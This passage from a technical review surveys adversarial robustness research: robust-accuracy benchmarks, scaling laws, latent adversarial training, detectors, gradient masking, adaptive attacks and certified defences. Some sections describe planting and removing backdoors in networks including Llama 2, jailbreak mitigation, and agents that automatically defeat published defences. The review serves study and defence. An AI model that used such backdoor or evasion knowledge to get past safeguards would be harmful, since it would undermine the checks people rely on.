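| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

Even the best CIFAR-10 model therefore gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack, compared with 6.4% normally. Smaller networks do much worse. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing would give 10%.

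The leaderboard's models date from 2018 to 2024, and two papers from June 2026 report improvements. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module that learns how strongly to scale down each channel of a layer. On a WideResNet-34-10, a common mid-sized design, the module raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.18% to 51.62% and lowered normal accuracy from 87.57% to 86.64%. The gain against 20-step PGD was about twice as large (from 51.58% to 58.33%), so part of that improvement does not carry over to stronger attacks.

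Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, changed the last layer of networks that others had already hardened. The usual last layer scores class $c$ by the dot product $w_c \cdot h$. Wang's layer uses the distance between $h$ and a typical point $p_c$ for the class:

$$z_c = -\|h - p_c\|_2$$

He argues that small changes in the activations usually alter distances by a smaller proportion than they alter dot products. With this layer, the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, but its normal accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

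The 76.4% is higher than the leaderboard's best figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Wang measured robust accuracy with his own attack procedure. The points $p_c$ depend partly on the network's predictions for the pictures in the batch, which can jump suddenly and mislead attacks that follow gradients. Wang designed his procedure to handle these jumps, so the result depends on how well it works.

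### What robustness costs in accuracy

Hardened networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do. The size of the gap depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the hardened models in VanillaBench are, on average, than each of three baselines.

| Dataset and budget | Best ordinary model | Same or similar design | Same design only |
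|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The first column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary model usually also has a stronger design. The second column compares networks of the same design where possible. For about half the models, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with that design, so VanillaBench substitutes a related one.

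At least one of these substitutions looks wrong. VanillaBench lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% accuracy, as 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same figure VanillaBench uses for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The typical CIFAR-100 baseline in its tables is 80.75%, so the last column is the safer estimate for CIFAR-100.

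Even networks of the same design can differ in their training. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models used extra training data, which probably hides some of the downside of hardening.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard average 93.65% accuracy on normal pictures, about six points more than the average for all 98. Larger networks and more data can improve both robustness and accuracy, but making a given network more robust may still reduce its accuracy somewhat, as happened with Wang's. Such a loss of accuracy is to be expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right that fragile patterns help a classifier on normal data.

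### Larger networks and more data

To find out how far this improvement could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. (This β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large they became. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are.

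Based on the formula, the previous record holder appeared too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same computation, had robust accuracy about one point higher. The largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% normal accuracy.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance on this dataset of small images in ten classes, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network.

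This forecast goes far beyond the range of the experiments and assumes that training methods stay the same. The leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' network but is more robust because of a method applied after training, which the formula doesn't cover. The forecast is still a strong argument against relying on scale alone.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied scaling without adversarial training. They tested 36 image classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as geometric masks, pasted objects and blur. Attack success rates were 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. At that rate, going from the smallest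 dataset to the largest would reduce attack success about as much as using ten times as many weights.

Larger models tended to be trained on more data, and the figure for data doesn't separate the two effects. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as much data were still slightly less robust. The attacks had no size limit and didn't use the networks' gradients, so these results can't be compared with accuracy at 8/255.

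### Perturbed pictures that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the predicted ceiling was partly due to the test. Researchers normally assume that a change of 8/255 does not change the correct answer, but an attack may have to visibly change a picture's content to fool a highly robust network.

The researchers collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered pictures, and the three people then classified the originals. An altered picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the picture appeared to show an object from the wrong class. Others showed no clear object.

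If people correctly classified every altered picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling formula predicts. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

The invalid pictures make up 28% of the network's errors, so the other 72% are real failures by this test. The study shows that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but the exact ceiling is uncertain. All three participants were authors, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the original pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The ceiling may also depend on the network under attack, since the altered pictures were designed to fool that particular network. The match between 90.46% and the scaling formula could therefore be partly a coincidence.

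### How much of the input space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why adversarial training has not solved the problem. They studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this set contains photographs of cats, but also an enormous number of inputs that look like noise to a person.

To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupied, using the participation ratio:

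$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If three directions have equal variance, $d$ is 3. If their variances are 1, 0.01 and 0.01, $d$ is about 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one line.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the region for a class had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Natural pictures of a class had about 10 dimensions by the same measure and about 20 by another. In the most robust networks, the region had about 250 dimensions. In an ordinary ImageNet network, it had over 130,000 of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures.

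Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every possible input. In their simplified model, the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space with $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

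where $R$ is the typical radius. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D - d$ directions, so the distance in those directions always remains. The second term is the distance left in the other directions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. With $D$ = 3,072, the first term is about 510 for 10 dimensions and only 2 for 3,060.

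This account predicts that more robust networks should have class regions with fewer dimensions, lying further from a random starting point. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, some samples from the smallest regions looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, although the search had started from noise.

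Both results come from the same search, so they are not independent. If a region lies close to every starting point, the search stops almost where it began. The samples are then still nearly random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, so a short distance is enough to produce a high dimension. The 90% threshold also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often exceed 95% confidence on test pictures, whereas robust ones typically have 60% to 70% on those they classify correctly. For a robust network, the threshold therefore selects only an unusually extreme part of the region it would classify as cat, and that part may have fewer dimensions than the rest.

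The distances don't match the size of real attacks either. The first term of the formula is about 470 for 250 dimensions, more than 90% of its value for natural pictures, yet the most robust networks still fail on about a quarter of pictures. A perturbation of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3. Such a small change can succeed because an attack only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, not reach a region of 90% confidence.

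Even a strong correlation across 18 networks wouldn't show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust, because adversarial training might cause both changes. Similarly, if adversarial training reduces superposition, that doesn't show that superposition made the network vulnerable. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the "frog" region still had about 3,016 dimensions, so a network can be considerably robust even when a class region nearly fills the space. The sample also left out networks whose gradients are hard to follow, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks. A better test would be to train networks to have smaller class regions without showing them any attacks, and then measure their robustness.

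### Perturbing activations during training

Adversarial training mostly protects against attacks that resemble the ones used in training. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on pictures covered with coloured geometric masks, the networks coped better with new mask shapes but not with new colours. A developer can't train on every possible attack, and certainly not on a backdoor trigger that nobody has found.

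Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into a first part $f$, which computes the activations at some layer, and a second part $g$, which turns them into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\right)$$

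and the latent version solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\right)$$

The only difference is whether the perturbation comes before or after $f$. Casper and colleagues aim to make the network withstand inputs its developers did not foresee, not to stop someone who can edit activations.

A backdoor shows how this could work. Adding the trigger to an input $x$ changes the activations by

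$$\delta_T = f_\theta(x_{\text{trigger}}) - f_\theta(x)$$

If $\delta_T$ has length at most ε, the inner maximisation covers it. A network with a low loss for every perturbation covered must give the right answer when the trigger appears, even if the trigger was unknown during training. This guarantee is only theoretical, because gradient search may miss $\delta_T$, and $\delta_T$ may be longer than ε. Casper and colleagues hope that the search is easier inside the network, where a few directions can represent a concept that only a very specific input would activate.

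Researchers planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet pictures, then trained it further on clean data, using latent adversarial training and ordinary adversarial training separately. They measured improvement by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between normal accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for backdoors triggered by a patch. For backdoors triggered by natural features of a picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training often left the network less robust to the 18 attacks than before.

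The results for language were weaker. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training had an advantage of about 1%. In the language model Llama 2 7B, it removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, even though the backdoors were the same. With both methods, some runs made a backdoor stronger. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing normal and robust performance across layers. A developer can't measure performance against unforeseen failures, so the published results may be better than a developer would get.

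### Later versions for language models

Most later work gives the perturbation a specific goal. In the version used in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), each prompt comes with a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6}\; L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\right) - L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\right)$$

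The perturbation makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training adjusts the weights to reverse this. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds a separate loss on ordinary requests, without any perturbation, so that the model remains useful. Targeted training no longer covers every kind of failure, since the developer has to know which behaviour to prevent, though not which prompts would cause it.

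Researchers have since applied the method to other problems. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses perturbed activations to make a model answer reworded prompts consistently, so the rewordings don't have to be collected. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that safety-trained models were still fragile to small changes in their activations. Training with perturbations at the most fragile layers made them more robust without harming their general performance. But the training and test examples came from the same benchmark, so the result is only weak evidence about unfamiliar failures.

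Training also requires a lot of computation, because every step includes an attack on a large model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces this by computing the attack on a smaller version of the model, which keeps only the most important neurons in some layers, and by training only a small set of added weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the added weights are about 2.1% of the model, and training takes 60 steps, with perturbations at four layers spread through the network.

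That work limits the length of the perturbation to 2.0, compared with 6.0 in the formula above. Neither figure means much by itself, because activations have different scales in different models and layers. Casper and colleagues had already found the perturbation size hard to interpret or to choose on principle. A person can look at a picture changed by 8/255 and judge whether the change is small, but nobody can do that for a change of 6.0 in a model's activations.

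### Activations that no input produces

A perturbed activation may not correspond to any real input. Suppose a layer turns one input number $x$ into two activations, $(x, -x)$. These always add up to zero, so a perturbation of (0.1, 0.1) leads to a state that no input can produce. Real layers have more complicated restrictions of the same kind. In a language model, the first activations come from a fixed list of tokens, so almost any small change to them produces a vector that matches no token.

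Casper and colleagues see an advantage in letting the latent attack produce states that no known input reaches, because the attack might then cover real inputs that the developers failed to find. But the network may use some of its capacity, and lose some accuracy, resisting states that will never occur.

To keep the perturbed activations realistic, they limited all of them to the range between the lowest and highest unperturbed activations in the current batch. This excludes the most extreme values but still allows impossible combinations, like the 20-year-old loan applicant with 35 years of work experience.

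Whether the unreachable states matter depends on the attacker. Someone who has downloaded the weights can edit the activations directly and so reach any state. For someone who can only send inputs, a perturbation matters only if some input produces activations close enough to cause the same behaviour. The results on images suggest that such inputs sometimes exist, since training against latent perturbations also helped against real patches and unfamiliar attacks. Researchers could test this more directly with the method that Sabour and colleagues used to give a picture of a car the activations of a dog. They would search for an input whose activations match the perturbed ones as closely as possible, and the remaining distance between the two would be an upper limit on how far the perturbed activations are from anything a real input can produce.

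## Detectors, hidden gradients and guaranteed bounds

A developer who can't retrain a network can try to detect manipulated inputs and have the system refuse to answer them. The network itself doesn't change, so it keeps its normal accuracy on the inputs it does answer.

### Following an input through the layers

When Sabour and colleagues altered a picture of a car so that its activations resembled those of a dog picture, the match was close in the layers just before the class scores but poor in the layers near the input. A manipulated picture may therefore resemble one class in early layers and another in later layers, and a detector can look for that change.

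Carrara, Falchi and colleagues built a detector of this kind in 2018. They chose a reference point $r_c^{(l)}$ for each class $c$ at each layer $l$, based on training pictures, and described every input by its distances to all of these points:

$$e(x) = \left( d\left(h^{(l)}(x),\, r_c^{(l)}\right) \right)_{l,\,c}$$

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and three layers. An ordinary cat picture might lie at distances 5, 3 and 1 from the cat points and 5, 6 and 8 from the dog points, so it gets steadily closer to the cats. An attacked cat picture might lie at 5, 4 and 7 from the cat points and 5, 6 and 2 from the dog points. At the last layer it looks like a dog, but few real dog pictures would show that sequence of distances. An earlier version of the detector had less information because it used only the nearest training pictures at a single layer.

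Carrara and colleagues report good results against common attacks, but they tested only attackers unaware of the detector. The detector is a function of the input, so an attacker who knows about it can try to fool both it and the network.

Another detector, A²D, attacks every input and measures how large a perturbation it needs to change the model's answer. Adversarial examples often lie just past a decision boundary, so they tend to need a smaller perturbation than ordinary images.

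### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. Among a million inputs there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

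Current detectors fall far short of that. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a vision transformer for ImageNet, with attacks limited to a Euclidean perturbation of 0.1. A²D caught 89.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 11.2%, while the paper's own detector caught all of them with a false alarm rate of 3.6%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 1,250 would be real for A²D and one in 360 for the newer detector.

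The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed share of attacks. If one input in 100 were an attack, 49% of the alarms in the first example would be real. How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens to the refused input. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending refused inputs to a fallback, such as a second login check, a human moderator or a safe stop for a self-driving car. A second login check for 3.6% of users seems tolerable. At the same rate, a car's camera that takes 30 frames a second would lose about one frame every second, and the car can't stop each time.

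### Gradients that lead nowhere

A defence can also appear to work because it disrupts the attack used to test it. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes this gradient useless without moving the decision boundary, measured robust accuracy rises even though the network is as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier receives a single number $x$ and answers "cat" if $x$ is at least 0.5 and "dog" otherwise. At $x = 0.53$, an attacker who can change the input by up to 0.05 follows the slope down to 0.48 and gets "dog". A defence that rounds the input down to the nearest tenth turns 0.53 into 0.5. Small changes to 0.53 then make no difference, so the slope is zero and an attack that follows it never moves. But 0.48 becomes 0.4, which is still "dog", so the defence stops this attack from finding the error without removing the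 error.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference, all claiming to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masking gradients, making them useless to attackers. Some contained steps with no proper slope, like the rounding above. Others used random choices that made the slope vary between runs, or computations so long that the slope shrank to nothing or exploded. Athalye and colleagues used better gradient estimates to defeat six completely, leaving them with 0% to 9% accuracy, and the seventh partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not depend on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which helps explain why so much later work builds on it.

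"Obfuscated" means something different for gradients than for explanations. An attacker obfuscates an explanation by making a heat map or concept reading misrepresent what a network does. Gradients are obfuscated when the designer of a defence hides them, often by accident. The network's behaviour is still visible, but its robust accuracy figure is misleading.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

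- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The rounding classifier shows at least three of these. The gradient attack fails at every budget, even an unlimited one, but one in five random guesses within 0.05 of the input succeeds.

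The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence does not obfuscate its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but researchers commonly came to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this practice, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

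### Testing with knowledge of the defence

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper also describes adaptive attacks on 13 recent defences from leading conferences. These attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence and showed that most gave no extra robustness, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive tests.

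Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Several of the defences also included adversarial training, but many of these were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack makes a network robust only to weak attacks.

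The researchers picked 13 defences that each illustrated a different idea, so the fact that all 13 failed doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they published the results for every defence they picked, so they didn't select the failures afterwards. Their result is strong evidence that a published adaptive test can be inadequate, even when its authors tried to do it properly.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, collects several more recent failures. Diffusion-based purification cleans a picture with an image generator before classification. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that its robustness collapses when the tester calculates the gradients correctly and repeats the random steps often enough, even with a majority vote over many cleaned copies. *Adversarial robustness overestimation and instability in TRADES* (2025) reported that TRADES training can itself mask gradients under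 some settings. This is less of a problem for leaderboard figures than it may seem, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence requires its own analysis. Language models may change that. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which the best agent defeated 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably defeat far more than 13%. Automated adaptive testing would help defenders find out that a defence fails before they publish it or rely on it.

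Talluri's own tool, Auto-ART, screens a network for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks. The abstract reports that it identifies masking in 92% of flagged configurations. That is 11 of 12 set-ups already known to mask gradients, and Talluri chose the main threshold to reach this rate, so the detection rate on new cases could be much lower.

The main signal is also questionable. It is the average length of the loss gradient, and a value above 0.1 counts as a sign of masking:

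$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{(x,y)} \left\|\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right\|_2 > 0.1$$

The rounding classifier is a standard example of masking, but it would pass this part of the test because its gradient is zero. The tool also uses two other signals, one of which compares attacks with and without access to the network. Removing the gradient signal lowered detection from 92% to 67% in those 12 set-ups, so the signal evidently helps there.

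### Robust under one norm, fragile under another

A correct measurement can mislead if it covers only one kind of change. Suppose two classifiers each compute a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs and have a gap of 0.5 between their top two scores. The even classifier gives every input a weight of 0.01, while the concentrated classifier gives ten inputs a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The table shows how far an attacker can move the score, assuming no input is already at its limit.

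| Budget | Even weights | Concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each value by up to 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| All changes adding up to 10 ($\ell_1$) | 0.10 | 10 |

The concentrated classifier withstands the $\ell_\infty$ attack but fails badly under the $\ell_1$ attack, which puts the whole budget into the ten inputs the classifier relies on. The even classifier withstands the $\ell_1$ attack but fails badly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

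Talluri found this pattern in ten CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, all adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Their robust accuracy fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across several kinds of change, and by 23.5 points under the worst kind for each network. (The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2.) In the four networks whose results Talluri shows separately, $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy the most.

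The direction of this result is solid, but its size depends on the budgets. There is no natural way to match budgets across norms, and a tester who allows larger $\ell_1$ changes will find a larger drop. MultiRobustBench, an earlier comparison by Dai and colleagues that Talluri also cites, tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. That figure also depends on the budgets. A developer who knows which changes a real attacker could make will learn more by testing those than by testing more norms.

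### Randomized smoothing

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound, a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer. Exact proofs are extremely hard to compute for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by certifying a different classifier, built from the network by adding noise and taking a vote:

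$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\left(f(x + \eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

To classify and certify a picture, they follow four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, add fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and take the network's most common answer as the candidate class $A$.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get class $A$.
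3. Use the count to calculate a value $p_A$ that the true probability of class $A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence, and take $p_B = 1 - p_A$ as the upper limit for any other class.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return class $A$ and a guaranteed radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The guaranteed radius, measured as a Euclidean length, is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

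The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, $R$ = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between the two classes is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. If 90% of the cloud lies on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. A shift of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the cloud on the "cat" side, and the vote can't change until the shift reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two class probabilities alone.

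The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over the picture would change each value by less than 0.5/255. By comparison, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows a length of up to 6.1.

The number of copies counted also limits the guaranteed radius. If 90% of 100,000 copies are classified as cats, the radius is 0.63, but with 1,000 copies it is only about 0.56. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, it can't exceed about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 test pictures would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, the figure *RRISE* (2026) gives in arguing for a faster method. An answer without a certificate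 takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of pictures.

### How much accuracy is certified

Ordinary networks do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with added noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before passing the picture to an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the formula applies regardless of what $f$ contains. But the denoiser misestimates some of the noise, so its output differs from the photographs the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that caused the most harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

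The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Denoiser and classifier trained on the worst errors (2025) | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

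The progress since 2019 is real, but the last row is less certain because Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 test pictures, which gives the 74% a margin of error of about nine points either way. Their classifier's accuracy on normal pictures was 79% at the noise level used for the two smaller radii and 68% at the level used for the two larger ones.

On CIFAR-10, the same method certified 62.8% of 500 images at a radius of 0.5, with a normal accuracy of 75.2%. The leaderboard's most robust network for that budget has 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% normal accuracy. The robustness figures aren't directly comparable, since only the certified one is a lower bound. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a modest network so that they could compare their method with earlier methods. Still, anyone who wants a proof currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

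Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They replace the noisy copies with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the picture. Their confidence bound allows for errors in sampling from this approximation, but the approximation itself may be inaccurate because a network can be far from linear within the range of the noise. They argue theoretically that the certificates are valid, but their figures should not be ranked alongside those in the table.

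### Networks with a known limit on their slope

A certificate can also come from the design of the network. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if its scores never move more than $L$ times as far as its input. For changes measured by Euclidean length, the answer $y$ can't change within

$$R(x) = \frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

If $L$ is 1 and the top score leads the next by 0.9, the radius is 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example. This certificate has no chance of error from sampling and takes one pass through the network.

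A useful $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid one, but if each of 20 layers could double a change, the result is about a million and the radius is too small to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to build the network from layers that can never enlarge a change and then train it to keep the highest score well above the others. These restrictions reduce accuracy, and the method can't be applied to existing networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

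Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality to build a detector with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker alters a picture by at most ε. If the altered picture has a certified radius above ε, the original lies within that radius and gets the same prediction, so the attack has failed. A system that rejects every input with a certified radius of ε or less therefore catches every successful attack of size at most ε, including adaptive ones.

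It also rejects every ordinary picture that lies near a boundary. For standard networks, where no useful $L$ is known, Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately around each input. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every attack within the budget, and between 62% and 82% of the attacks also met the conditions for a formal guarantee. But at a budget of 0.5, one of the two detectors rejected 93.6% of ordinary pictures. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

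### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about a picture can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy deals with this on a test set by counting only correct answers, but the correct answers for new inputs are unknown. Certificates also depend on the verification software being correct. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of tests by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established network verification programs.

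Many changes that don't affect the correct answer are far larger than any certified radius. Brightening an ImageNet picture by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than three steps in 255, is a change with a Euclidean length of 3.9. A sticker that covers a sixteenth of the picture and changes the values there by 0.3 has a length of about 29. The bee with a traffic light pasted on it is therefore far outside the guarantee, as is a wider smile or a thicker pen stroke. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes smoothing guarantees as covering additive perturbations. Researchers have extended certificates to some geometric changes, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that these still can't cover every way of altering a picture, and its own guarantees don't apply to the text of a prompt.

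The answer may or may not change beyond the radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have built attacks specifically against certified defences. The theorem covers only perturbations inside the radius, so a successful attack of this kind doesn't refute it, but it does show that a certified model isn't necessarily secure.

These certificates also cover only the predicted class. For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever the function with the ripple, $f = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$, is positive. At the point (1, 0), no change shorter than 0.99 can alter that answer, because $x_1$ stays above 0.01 and the ripple subtracts at most 0.01. But moving $x_2$ by 0.0314, less than a thirtieth of that distance, turns the gradient from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which reverses the second score in the explanation. Showing that a heat map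 or list of concepts is stable requires a separate proof, and the existing bounds for concept readings are still very loose.
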